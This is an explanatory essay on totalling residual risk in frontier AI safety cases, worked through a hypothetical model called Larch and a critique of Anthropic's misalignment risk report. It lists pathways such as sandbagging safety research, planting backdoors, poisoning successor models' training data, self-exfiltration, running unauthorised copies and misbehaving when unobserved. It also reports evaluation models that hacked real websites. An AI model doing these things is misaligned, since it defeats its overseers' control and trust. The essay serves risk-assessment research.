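# Aggregating residual risk in AI developers' safety cases: novel and interacting hazards

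## What residual risk means in a safety case

In a safety case, the developer of a system argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use it for a stated purpose without unacceptable risk. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Since 2024, some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have used them in decisions about training, using or releasing a model. Safeguards reduce the risk from such a model but don't eliminate it, and the risk that remains is called residual risk. Whoever makes the decision needs to know how likely a catastrophe is with all the safeguards in place, and how far to trust that estimate.

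Residual risk in a safety case is the total likelihood of harm from all dangers combined. Developers usually assess dangers separately, with one assessment for biological weapons and another for cyberattacks, but releasing a model exposes the world to all of them at once.

### The basic terms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For an AI model, the hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm.

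Suppose a developer wants to release a chat model called Larch. One hazard is Larch's ability to help a person with little training make a dangerous pathogen. A pathway is one specific sequence of events leading from that hazard to a harm. For example, the person opens an account, words the questions so that Larch does not refuse them, evades the software that scans conversations, makes the pathogen by following Larch's instructions, and releases it. Severity is the size of the resulting harm, and likelihood is the probability of the harm over a stated period, such as a year. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm, such as the scanning software or Larch's training to refuse such questions.

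Severity needs a stated scale, and published scales differ. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues discuss another definition that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars. Two developers could therefore publish the same probability of "catastrophe" while referring to quite different levels of harm.

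Some residual risk is unavoidable. A nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill because it runs on radioactive material. Feakins and colleagues see a parallel in language models, whose training data is so large that developers cannot fully remove dangerous knowledge from it. Developers can train the model to refuse and add further guardrails, but somebody must then accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection.

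Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the AI laboratory's policy on severe risks, separates inherent risk from residual risk. Staff first assess inherent risk, which is what the model could contribute to harm without safeguards. They then apply safeguards, assess the residual risk and decide whether it is acceptable. For misuse, they may take into account what other public models already offer. If a rival's model is equally capable and less protected, the company counts the added risk of its own release as low. A residual risk figure can therefore measure the harm a release adds to what is already possible, which may be much less than the total harm the model could contribute to.

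Developers can keep these judgements in a risk register, a list of hazards with the likelihood, severity and safeguards for each. Safety engineers use a similar document, the hazard log, to track which hazards still need work. A short register for Larch might look like the one below. The figures are invented, and "severe harm" means at least 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

| Hazard | Safeguards | Yearly chance of severe harm, no safeguards | Yearly chance, with safeguards |
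|---|---|---|---|
| Larch helps a novice make a pathogen | Refusal training, monitoring | 20 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Larch helps criminals attack a power grid | Refusal training, identity checks, monitoring | 50 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Larch, at work inside the company, disables a security control | Restricted access, monitoring | 10 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

The last column lists the residual risk for each row. A register of this kind doesn't include reasons to believe its figures, so the safety case has to provide them.

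### Claims, arguments and evidence

At the top of a safety case stands the main claim, the statement that everything else supports. Arguments connect it to narrower claims, and evidence supports the narrowest. For Larch's first row, a much shortened version would run:

- Claim: releasing Larch to the public does not pose an unacceptable risk of biological attack.
- Argument: a novice would need Larch's help at several steps, and the safeguards block that help at enough of them.
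- Evidence: results from testers who spent weeks trying to extract the help.

Buhl and colleagues add two parts to a safety case's argument and evidence: objectives, which define "safe enough", and scope, which sets the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Their example case for a frontier model defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Larch's pathogen row, at 1 in 10,000, would exceed that limit by a factor of a thousand if the harm took the form of deaths. No trial of a new model could directly observe a rate as low as one in ten million, so the safety case would have to rely mainly on argument.

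*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template for cyber misuse as its test case. The template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that it poses no risk of novel ones. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for the claim about novel attacks but no argument for why that evidence is enough. This matters for any total of residual risk, because the reader cannot tell what the test results leave uncovered.

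*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes a threshold-based argument, in which the developer estimates the residual risk and shows that it is tolerable, from a guideline-based one, in which the developer shows that it followed a recognised safety framework. A guideline-based argument does not need a figure for residual risk, but somebody must still have shown that following the framework keeps the risk low enough.

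### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues trace the wider spread of safety cases to accidents in energy, petrochemicals and transport between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in those sectors had shown safety by following fixed design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine their systems as a whole. Aviation, defence and, later, makers of self-driving cars also adopted safety cases. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence either way, and critics have long warned that a polished document can give false assurance.

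The proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI dates from 2024, when Buhl and colleagues published their paper and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made safety cases a research programme. AISI judged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then, because every method of controlling them depended on unresolved scientific questions.

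Developers at first mentioned safety cases but have since begun to require them in some circumstances. Google DeepMind (2025) described reviewing safety cases before external launches of models that reach a "critical capability level", the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At the time, it was extending the reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research. In its 2026 framework, the company keeps the requirement and concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose.

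OpenAI took up safety cases later. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines covered only that training stage, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

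It is harder to establish how much safety cases affect developers' decisions. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The developer mainly claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but could not determine whether the company had used it in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as a research exercise.

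### The chance of harm and confidence in the claim

A safety case can contain two probabilities that readers easily confuse. One is the chance of harm that a claim states, such as the claim that Larch's pathogen hazard has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing severe harm in a year. The other is confidence, the degree of belief that the claim is true.

Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sunshine all day tomorrow. In the past, she was wrong on one in 20 of the days for which she predicted sun. If her record is a guide to the future, she can be 95% confident in the forecast. That 95% describes her method and her reasons, and it would be separate from any probability in the forecast itself, such as a 70% chance of sun.

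A developer can make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept lower confidence in it. Or it can claim only that the probability of a given loss stays below some figure, which is easier to believe. Barrett and colleagues express the overall belief that a deployed system will be safe as an unspecified function, $P_{dss} = f(P_c, P_{conf})$, where $P_c$ is the probability of safety stated in the claim and $P_{conf}$ is the confidence in the argument for it.

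Elementary probability supplies a simple version. Let $c$ be the confidence that the claim is true, $p$ the chance of harm if it is true and $q$ the chance of harm if it is false. The overall chance of harm is then

$$c\,p + (1 - c)\,q.$$

Suppose we have 95% confidence in Larch's claim, and the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 if the claim holds and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. The overall chance of harm is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the claimed figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. A decision-maker who sees only the claimed figure therefore misses most of the risk. The weakest input is $q$, the chance of harm if the claim is wrong, because developers who have argued for one figure have rarely studied what would follow if it were mistaken. Confidence is also hard to quantify. Barrett and colleagues tried numerical methods and found credible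 values difficult to obtain.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty about harm comes from chance and from lack of knowledge. Chance variation remains even when the odds are known exactly, as with the next throw of a fair die. Lack of knowledge concerns the odds themselves, as when somebody may have loaded the die. If Larch's monitoring catches 99 of every 100 dangerous conversations, chance determines which one it misses. But the developer may not know whether that rate would hold against people who have not yet tried to evade the monitoring. More testing can reduce uncertainty about the rate, but it can't remove chance variation.

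For a new AI system, most of the uncertainty about risk comes from lack of knowledge. An engineer who estimates how often a valve sticks can draw on years of records from similar valves, but AI developers have little comparable data. In its November 2025 report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data", and offered them as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve priority. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models. AISI found that specialists disagree strongly about how likely severe harms are and whether particular safety methods work.

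The weather analogy fails here because the forecaster's 95% is based on a long record of forecasts checked against outcomes. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI safety cases, so a stated confidence in one of them rests on judgement.

### Two assumptions behind a total

The simplest way to estimate total residual risk is to list the hazards, estimate the risk from each and combine the results. This method assumes that the list is nearly complete. Its most basic version also assumes that hazards and safeguard failures occur independently, so that one does not make another more likely.

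*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives grounds to doubt that developers can list every hazard. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind's framework treated misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as separate categories, and so did not cover harms that combine misuse with misalignment. They also challenged the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. Two software failures caused large losses without any concealment. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and in 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate action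 by a model, and the Knight loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike failure still shows that a single change accepted under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm.

The arithmetic depends just as much on independence. OpenAI describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Suppose that Larch's refusal training and its monitoring each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both safeguards fail together on 1 request in 10,000, but if the same disguised wording defeats both, they fail together on about 1 in 100. Hazards can also be linked. The reviewers of the Gemini case describe how a model already in use could weaken a company's defences against a later model, either by intent or because staff had come to rely on it too much. Larch's register lists monitoring in all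 three rows, so a single flaw in monitoring could raise all three likelihoods at once.

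## Dividing the total into parts that can be added

Larch's register lists residual risks of 1, 5 and 2 in 10,000 a year. They can be added, for a total of 8 in 10,000, because each is a yearly chance of severe harm. Separate teams working on biology, cybersecurity and misalignment may measure risk differently. Before adding their figures, a developer has to convert them to a common unit and period, and check that no risk is counted twice or left out.

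### What addition requires

The unit can be either the chance of an event above some threshold of harm or expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Either works if every row uses the same unit, but the choice affects which hazards dominate the total. Suppose two hazards each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing severe harm, but the first would kill 1,000 people and the second a million. If the developer adds chances of severe harm, the two count equally and come to 2 in 10,000. If it adds expected deaths, the first contributes 0.1 deaths a year and the second contributes 100, so the first makes up only about 0.1% of the total.

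Estimates that cover different periods also need converting to the same period before they are added. If the years are independent, a 1% chance each year becomes a 9.6% chance of at least one event over ten years. This is slightly less than 10% because some decades would contain more than one event. An estimate for a model's whole time on the market can't be added to a yearly total until somebody decides how long that time will be.

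Overlap between rows makes the total too high. Suppose Larch's developer adds a fourth row to the register, for people who get around the refusal training and use Larch to cause mass harm. Some of those people would be making pathogens, and the pathogen row already includes them. One remedy is a rule that assigns every possible catastrophe to exactly one row, such as the row for whatever went wrong first.

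Gaps make the total too low, because a harm that belongs to no row adds nothing to it. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found such a gap for harms that combine misuse with misalignment. A developer that wants a cautious upper estimate can therefore tolerate some overlap, but a gap could leave the estimate below the true risk.

### Why scores from a risk matrix do not add

Many organisations rate hazards on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, from green for minor risks to red for serious ones, and in some matrices also a score, usually the likelihood grade multiplied by the severity grade. The grades only put hazards in order, so adding the scores does not give a meaningful total.

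In a matrix with five grades of likelihood and five of loss, where each grade is ten times the one below it, three hypothetical hazards would score as follows.

| Hazard | Likelihood grade | Severity grade | Score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (1 in 1,000) | 3 ($100 million) | 9 | $100,000 |
| B | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 5 ($10 billion) | 5 | $100,000 |
| C | 1 (1 in 100,000) | 1 ($1 million) | 1 | $10 |

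Hazards A and B have the same expected loss, but A's score is nearly twice B's. Adding the scores distorts the comparison further. Ten hazards like C have a combined score of 10, which is higher than A's, although their combined expected loss is $100 a year and A's is $100,000.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose one hazard has a 0.9% yearly chance of a $9 billion loss and another has a 1.1% yearly chance of a $1.1 billion loss. If the matrix has a likelihood boundary at 1% and puts all losses from $1 billion to $10 billion in one severity band, the second hazard gets the higher likelihood grade and the same severity grade, even though the expected loss from the first is nearly seven times as large.

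Cox calculated that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under a tenth. They do worst when the frequent hazards are mild and the rare ones severe, and he found that decisions based on them can then be worse than random. Catastrophic AI hazards are rare and severe, so a matrix that also includes everyday faults is likely to fit this pattern.

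MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a severity scale with similar limits for a heat map of AI risks. The scale's top band for economic damage runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion, so two hazards in the same cell could differ a hundredfold. The top band for deaths starts at one million and extends to threats to humanity's existence. Other columns cover harms such as the loss of privacy and the collapse of democracy, but the scale provides no way to convert one type of harm into another. When a hazard could cause several types of harm, the experts were to use the highest severity level, so the score omits the others.

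Numerical ranges avoid most of these problems. If one hazard has a yearly risk of between 1 and 10 in 10,000 and another has a yearly risk of between 2 and 20 in 10,000, the sum of the two risks is between 3 and 30 in 10,000. That range is wide, but it is correct if both inputs are correct.

### Acceptable parts and an unacceptable total

Suppose Larch's developer accepts any hazard with a yearly risk below 2 in 10,000. Ten hazards at 1 in 10,000 each would all pass, although their total is 10 in 10,000. The developer could also get a failing hazard accepted by splitting it. The power-grid row in the original register fails at 5 in 10,000, but five rows for five regional grids, at 1 in 10,000 each, would pass without any change to Larch or its safeguards. If the limit applies only to single rows, whether a hazard passes therefore depends partly on how the developer divides the list.

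ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to reduce and evaluate each risk separately. The manufacturer must then evaluate the overall residual risk by weighing all the remaining risks together against the benefits of the device's intended use. For example, an infusion pump might carry small chances of an overdose, an electric shock and an infection. Each risk might be tolerable, but a patient on the pump faces all three. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards or change the device or its intended use.

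The standard has no formula for combining the risks. The manufacturer chooses a method and sets its criteria for the overall risk in advance, in a risk management plan. Once its devices are in use, it can compare its judgement with complaints and injury reports. Larch's developer cannot wait for a record of catastrophes, so it relies more on the arithmetic.

### Three hazards with two safeguards each

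Rounder figures for Larch make that arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose each of its three hazards has a 1% chance a year of producing an event that would be catastrophic if nothing stopped it. The three events are a capable person setting out to make a pathogen with Larch's help, a criminal group using Larch to attack a power grid, and Larch beginning to disable a security control inside the company. Each hazard has two safeguards, one of which is monitoring, and each safeguard fails 10% of the time.

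If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one hazard is

$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. The three hazards add up to 3 in 10,000.

Strictly speaking, that sum is an upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. To see why, imagine 10,000 years of running Larch, with each hazard causing a catastrophe in one of them. If the catastrophes fall in three different years, then 3 years in the 10,000 contain a catastrophe. If two of them fall in the same year, only 2 years do. If all three coincide, only 1 does. No arrangement gives more than 3. Mathematicians know this rule as Boole's inequality, or the union bound:

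$$P(A \text{ or } B \text{ or } C) \le P(A) + P(B) + P(C).$$

If the three hazards are independent, the exact figure is 2.9997 in 10,000, so the sum barely overstates the chance. The rule also holds when the hazards are linked. The developer can therefore add the three figures without knowing whether an attack on a power grid makes a pathogen attack more or less likely in the same year, as long as each figure already allows for any such effect.

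The bound becomes less informative as the parts grow. Fifty independent hazards at 5% each add up to 250%, while the chance of at least one event is about 92%. This gap hardly matters for the small probabilities in most catastrophic-risk estimates.

Boole's inequality justifies adding the hazards' probabilities, but not the 1 in 10,000 assigned to each hazard. That figure comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of the safeguards, which requires the safeguards to fail independently. If they do not, each hazard's figure is wrong and the sum may be far too low. The chance of at least one catastrophe also does not distinguish a year with one catastrophe from a year with three. A developer that cares about the difference can add expected harm instead, which sums exactly whether or not the hazards are linked.

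### How Anthropic divided misalignment risk

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used expected harm when it divided up the risk from misalignment in its *Risk Report* for August 2026. The report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter applies to two models, Mythos 5 and an internal one called Model 2, and its main argument consists of eight numbered claims.

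*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the definitions behind those claims. Anthropic treats misalignment as a property of a single computation by a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after mitigation.

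Anthropic first splits this total into three:

$$R = R_{\text{listed}} + R_{\text{other}} + R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

The first term is the risk from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. $R_{\text{other}}$ is the risk from natural misalignment that causes harm through any other pathway. $R_{\text{engineered}}$ is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately built into a model, for example by tampering with its training data.

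Two of the eight pathways concern safety research, which a model could harm by sandbagging (quietly doing worse than it can) or by targeted sabotage. In two others, a model helps misaligned successors, either by planting backdoors in code or by poisoning their training data. A model could also copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. In the last two pathways, a model undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

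These pathways can overlap, since a model might plant a backdoor in order to run an unauthorised copy of itself. Anthropic avoids counting such a case twice because it does not add the pathways to one another. It divides the listed part by type of misalignment instead:

$$R_{\text{listed}} = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}.$$

Known misalignment is the kind and degree of misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have. The other two terms cover misalignment that Anthropic does not know about and that is severe, meaning it could contribute to a listed pathway. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss.

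thezvi calls this division an accounting identity, because every case must be known or unknown, and every unknown case must be pervasive or context-dependent. He accepts it as true but doubts its usefulness, since he does not know how anyone would sum the expected harm from individual computations. He also objects to the boundary between the two unknown types. A model might behave badly whenever it is confident that nobody is testing it. That would count as context-dependent, although the context could include most of the model's real work. The addition would still be valid, but "context-dependent" would then be a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

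The top-level categories may also overlap. If Mythos 5 had poisoned Model 2's training data, the resulting harm could count both under the poisoning pathway for Mythos 5 and as engineered misalignment for Model 2. That would only make the total too high. The exclusions matter more because they can make it too low. According to thezvi, the chapter leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, and cyber risk is not among the report's core threat models. Even a perfect sum would therefore cover only one type of danger. The scope may also change between editions. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first chapter on autonomy is headed "Sabotage", so any comparison of ratings across the two editions has to allow for such a change.

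### The factors and the claims behind them

Anthropic treats each part of the listed risk as a product of three factors:

$$R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i.$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that mitigation fails to prevent. Each Larch hazard fits the same formula. The probability of the event is 1%, the harm is one catastrophe, and the two safeguards together fail to prevent 1% of that harm, which again gives 1 in 10,000.

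Every factor for Larch is a number, whereas Anthropic's claims describe the factors in words. The table below restates those claims as ratings, so "likely to be mitigated" becomes a low unmitigated fraction.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
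| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, in one rating with harm (Claim 4) | Low, in one rating with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The other claims do not supply a factor. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and most of the other claims depend on it. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and this is Anthropic's reason for treating $R_{\text{other}}$ as small. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low.

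Anthropic cannot argue that known misalignment is improbable, so it argues that the harm is limited and points to mitigations. thezvi finds Claim 2 reasonable if it concerns only active catastrophic harm. He notes that the models already do plenty of smaller harm, which this total excludes.

Claim 3 rests on four narrower claims. According to Anthropic, experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, a set of tests of how the models behave, each suggest that unknown pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". None of these ratings is as strong as the "very unlikely" in Claim 3, so the four claims must together support a stronger conclusion than any one does alone.

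An argument against misalignment strengthens the case made by the others only if it adds new evidence. Suppose we start from even odds and make four observations, each four times as probable if the model is not misaligned as if it is. The chance of misalignment falls to about 1 in 257 if the observations are independent, but only to 1 in 5 if they are all the same observation made in different ways. Anthropic's four arguments fall somewhere between these extremes, since they draw on different work but several assume that a badly misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of it.

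Claim 4 concerns misalignment that testing is more likely to miss, and Anthropic is less confident in it than in Claim 3. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true but that the evidence for it is little more than the company's experience so far.

The unmitigated fraction in the formula is the fraction of *harm* that mitigation fails to prevent, which can differ greatly from the fraction of incidents it misses. Suppose mitigation stops nine incidents that would each have caused 1 unit of harm but misses one that causes 91 units. It has stopped 90% of the incidents but only 9% of the harm. These incidents could be described as "likely to be mitigated" even though the unmitigated fraction is 0.91.

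Anthropic partly deals with this by dividing Claim 5 into cases. It rates mitigation as likely for sandbagging and for both reversible and irreversible threats from internal use. For use outside the company, it rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" but considers catastrophic harm less likely to begin with. The overall rating depends on how well mitigation works in each case and how much harm that case contributes, so a weak rating for a case that contributes little harm need not lower the overall rating much.

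The argument for reversible threats is that a model would have to try repeatedly, so Anthropic would catch at least one attempt and respond. thezvi is sceptical because of a lapse in Anthropic's own testing. During evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. Evaluations are less direct evidence about everyday internal use, but the lapse shows that repeated bad behaviour can go unnoticed for some time.

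thezvi rejects Claim 6, on the mitigation of unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, he argues, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and is unlikely to have mitigated it. His objection follows from the formula, because $U_i$ is the fraction that gets through *given* that the misalignment has occurred and nobody knows about it. Safeguards that work well against problems the company has noticed may do much less in that situation. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" already makes some allowance for this, and the very low probability in Claim 3 carries most of the weight.

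### Whether the words add up

Anthropic reasons that the claims make the listed risk "very low", but rates it "low" out of caution because uncertainty has increased. Multiplying several low factors can give a very low product. Whether the sum of such products is also very low depends on numbers that these verbal ratings don't specify.

Suppose "very low" means an expected harm of up to 10 in 10,000 of a catastrophe a year, and "low" means anything above that up to 100 in 10,000. The following figures, all invented, fit Anthropic's ratings:

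- **Known misalignment:** it is certain to occur, the expected harm is 20 in 10,000 of a catastrophe, and one-fifth gets through, which leaves 4 in 10,000.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment:** the probability is 10 in 10,000, the harm is a full catastrophe, and two-fifths gets through, which also leaves 4 in 10,000.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment:** probability and harm together come to 20 in 10,000, and one-fifth gets through, which again leaves 4 in 10,000.

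The risk from each part is very low, but the total is 12 in 10,000, which is low. If mitigation removed nine-tenths of the risk in each part instead of four-fifths, the total would be 6 in 10,000, which is very low. "Likely to be mitigated" could describe either fraction, so it is consistent with both totals.

Engineered misalignment is simpler. Its expected harm is added to the total, and expected harm cannot be negative, so the total is at least as large as this one part. If this part is "low", the total cannot be "very low" on the same scale. As thezvi observes, Claim 8 alone makes the overall risk at least "low".

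The claims support a "very low" total only if "low" means a smaller risk in Claim 8 than in the overall rating. Reading "low" in Claim 8 as a ceiling, so that the risk is low or less, is not enough. The total might then be very low, but the claims would not establish it, because if one part could be as high as "low", so could the total. thezvi doubts that the words "very low", "low" and "medium" have any strict definition.

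Anthropic also uses Claim 8 to justify limiting the rest of its analysis to misalignment that arises naturally. Leaving out part of the risk is reasonable when that part is much smaller than the rest. But Anthropic rates the omitted part "low" and the part it studies "very low", so most of the risk could lie in the part it analyzes least. Anthropic argues that the omitted risk is low because a dangerous flaw would be hard to build in undetected and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that somebody might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than they intended.

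The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in February. That rating is consistent with Claim 8. thezvi quotes and disputes Anthropic's view that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". On a single scale they cannot support that rating, because adding the risks gives "low" even without extra caution. Uncertainty is a further reason for the higher rating, since expected harm should already include the chance that the claims are wrong, as the overall risk for Larch's pathogen hazard did. thezvi leans towards "medium".

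Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the chapter for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so their agreement is more a check on the reasoning than new evidence about the models.

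Anthropic (2026) says on the web page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, that these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Readers could check the misalignment total if each rating came with a range, even a wide one. For instance, if "low" in Claim 8 meant at most 5 in 10,000 and the listed pathways came to at most 4, the unlisted pathways would have to contribute less than 1 to guarantee a total below 10 in 10,000.

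## Estimating the probability of one pathway

The 1 in 10,000 figure for Larch's pathogen hazard rested on an assumed 1% yearly chance of a dangerous attempt. To replace such an assumption with an estimate, analysts usually split the pathway into smaller steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. This helps only if the steps are easier to estimate than the whole pathway.

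### From a pathway to a chain of probabilities

Four estimates are enough for a simple version of the pathogen pathway:

- There is a 20% chance that, during the year, somebody with the intent and the basic means tries to cause a catastrophe with a pathogen and turns to Larch for help.
- Such a person would succeed 1% of the time without Larch and 6% of the time with its full help, so Larch adds 5 percentage points.
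- Refusal training fails to stop 10% of these people.
- Monitoring misses 10% of those who get past refusal training.

The added risk is then

$$0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001.$$

The first two numbers multiply to the original 1%. Every number after the first is a conditional probability, which means that it applies only to cases in which the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps, the general rule is

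$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B),$$

where the bar means "given that". The 10% for monitoring must therefore describe people who have already beaten the refusal training. They are probably more skilled than the average person who types a dangerous question, so a miss rate measured on all dangerous conversations could be too low.

The second estimate counts only the risk that Larch adds. People who would have succeeded without it contribute another 20 in 10,000 a year, twenty times as much. The calculation also assumes that nobody new tries because of Larch.

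Each probability needs a unit as well. A 10% failure rate for refusal training could mean 10% of requests or 10% of people. If every request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, somebody who made ten requests would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The chain above needs the rate per person, counting all of that person's attempts.

The last step is to estimate the size of the harm. Suppose 90% of successful releases would kill 1,000 people and the other 10% would kill 100,000. The average is 10,900 deaths per successful release, so the expected toll from Larch is about 1.1 deaths a year. More than 90% of that toll comes from the rare large outbreaks.

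### Fault trees, event trees and simulation

A single chain works when a pathway has only one route. For harms with several routes, engineers use other tools, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews and adapts to AI.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient. For Larch to give an attacker its full help, refusal training and monitoring must both fail, so an AND gate joins them. Refusal training might fail because the attacker disguises the questions, or because the attacker retrains a customised copy of Larch to stop refusing. If each method works 5% of the time, independently of the other, the OR gate gives

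$$0.05 + 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0975,$$

or about 10%. The subtraction avoids double-counting the attackers for whom both methods work.

Fault trees also show minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the unwanted event. In one such set, disguised questions get past one safeguard and the other, monitoring, misses them. Someone who stole Larch's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without either safeguard, so theft is a cut set on its own. If 1% of attackers had a stolen copy, theft would add as much to the probability of the unwanted event as both safeguards failing together.

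An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each safeguard. Of 1,000 people who ask Larch for help with a pathogen, refusal training stops 900, monitoring stops 90 of the other 100, and 10 get full help. The tree can also include intermediate outcomes, such as an attacker getting answers to half the questions before monitoring catches them. An example from Touzet and colleagues begins with the release of a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure, and its outcomes range up to a widespread power failure. Engineers often use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree shows the order of the safeguards, and a fault tree for each safeguard gives its probability of failure.

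Monte Carlo simulation accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. The analyst gives each step a range of possible values, and a computer draws one value per step, multiplies them and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each of Larch's four estimates is 90% likely to be within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the simulated risk has a median of 1 in 10,000 and a 90% range from about 0.1 to 9 in 10,000. The average is about 2.4 in 10,000, because the high values raise it more than the low values lower it. A developer that multiplies its best guesses could therefore report less than half the expected risk.

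The result is sensitive to the assumption about errors. If one person made all four estimates and was too optimistic every time, the errors would compound, and the pathway's true probability could be up to 81 times the estimate, or 81 in 10,000.

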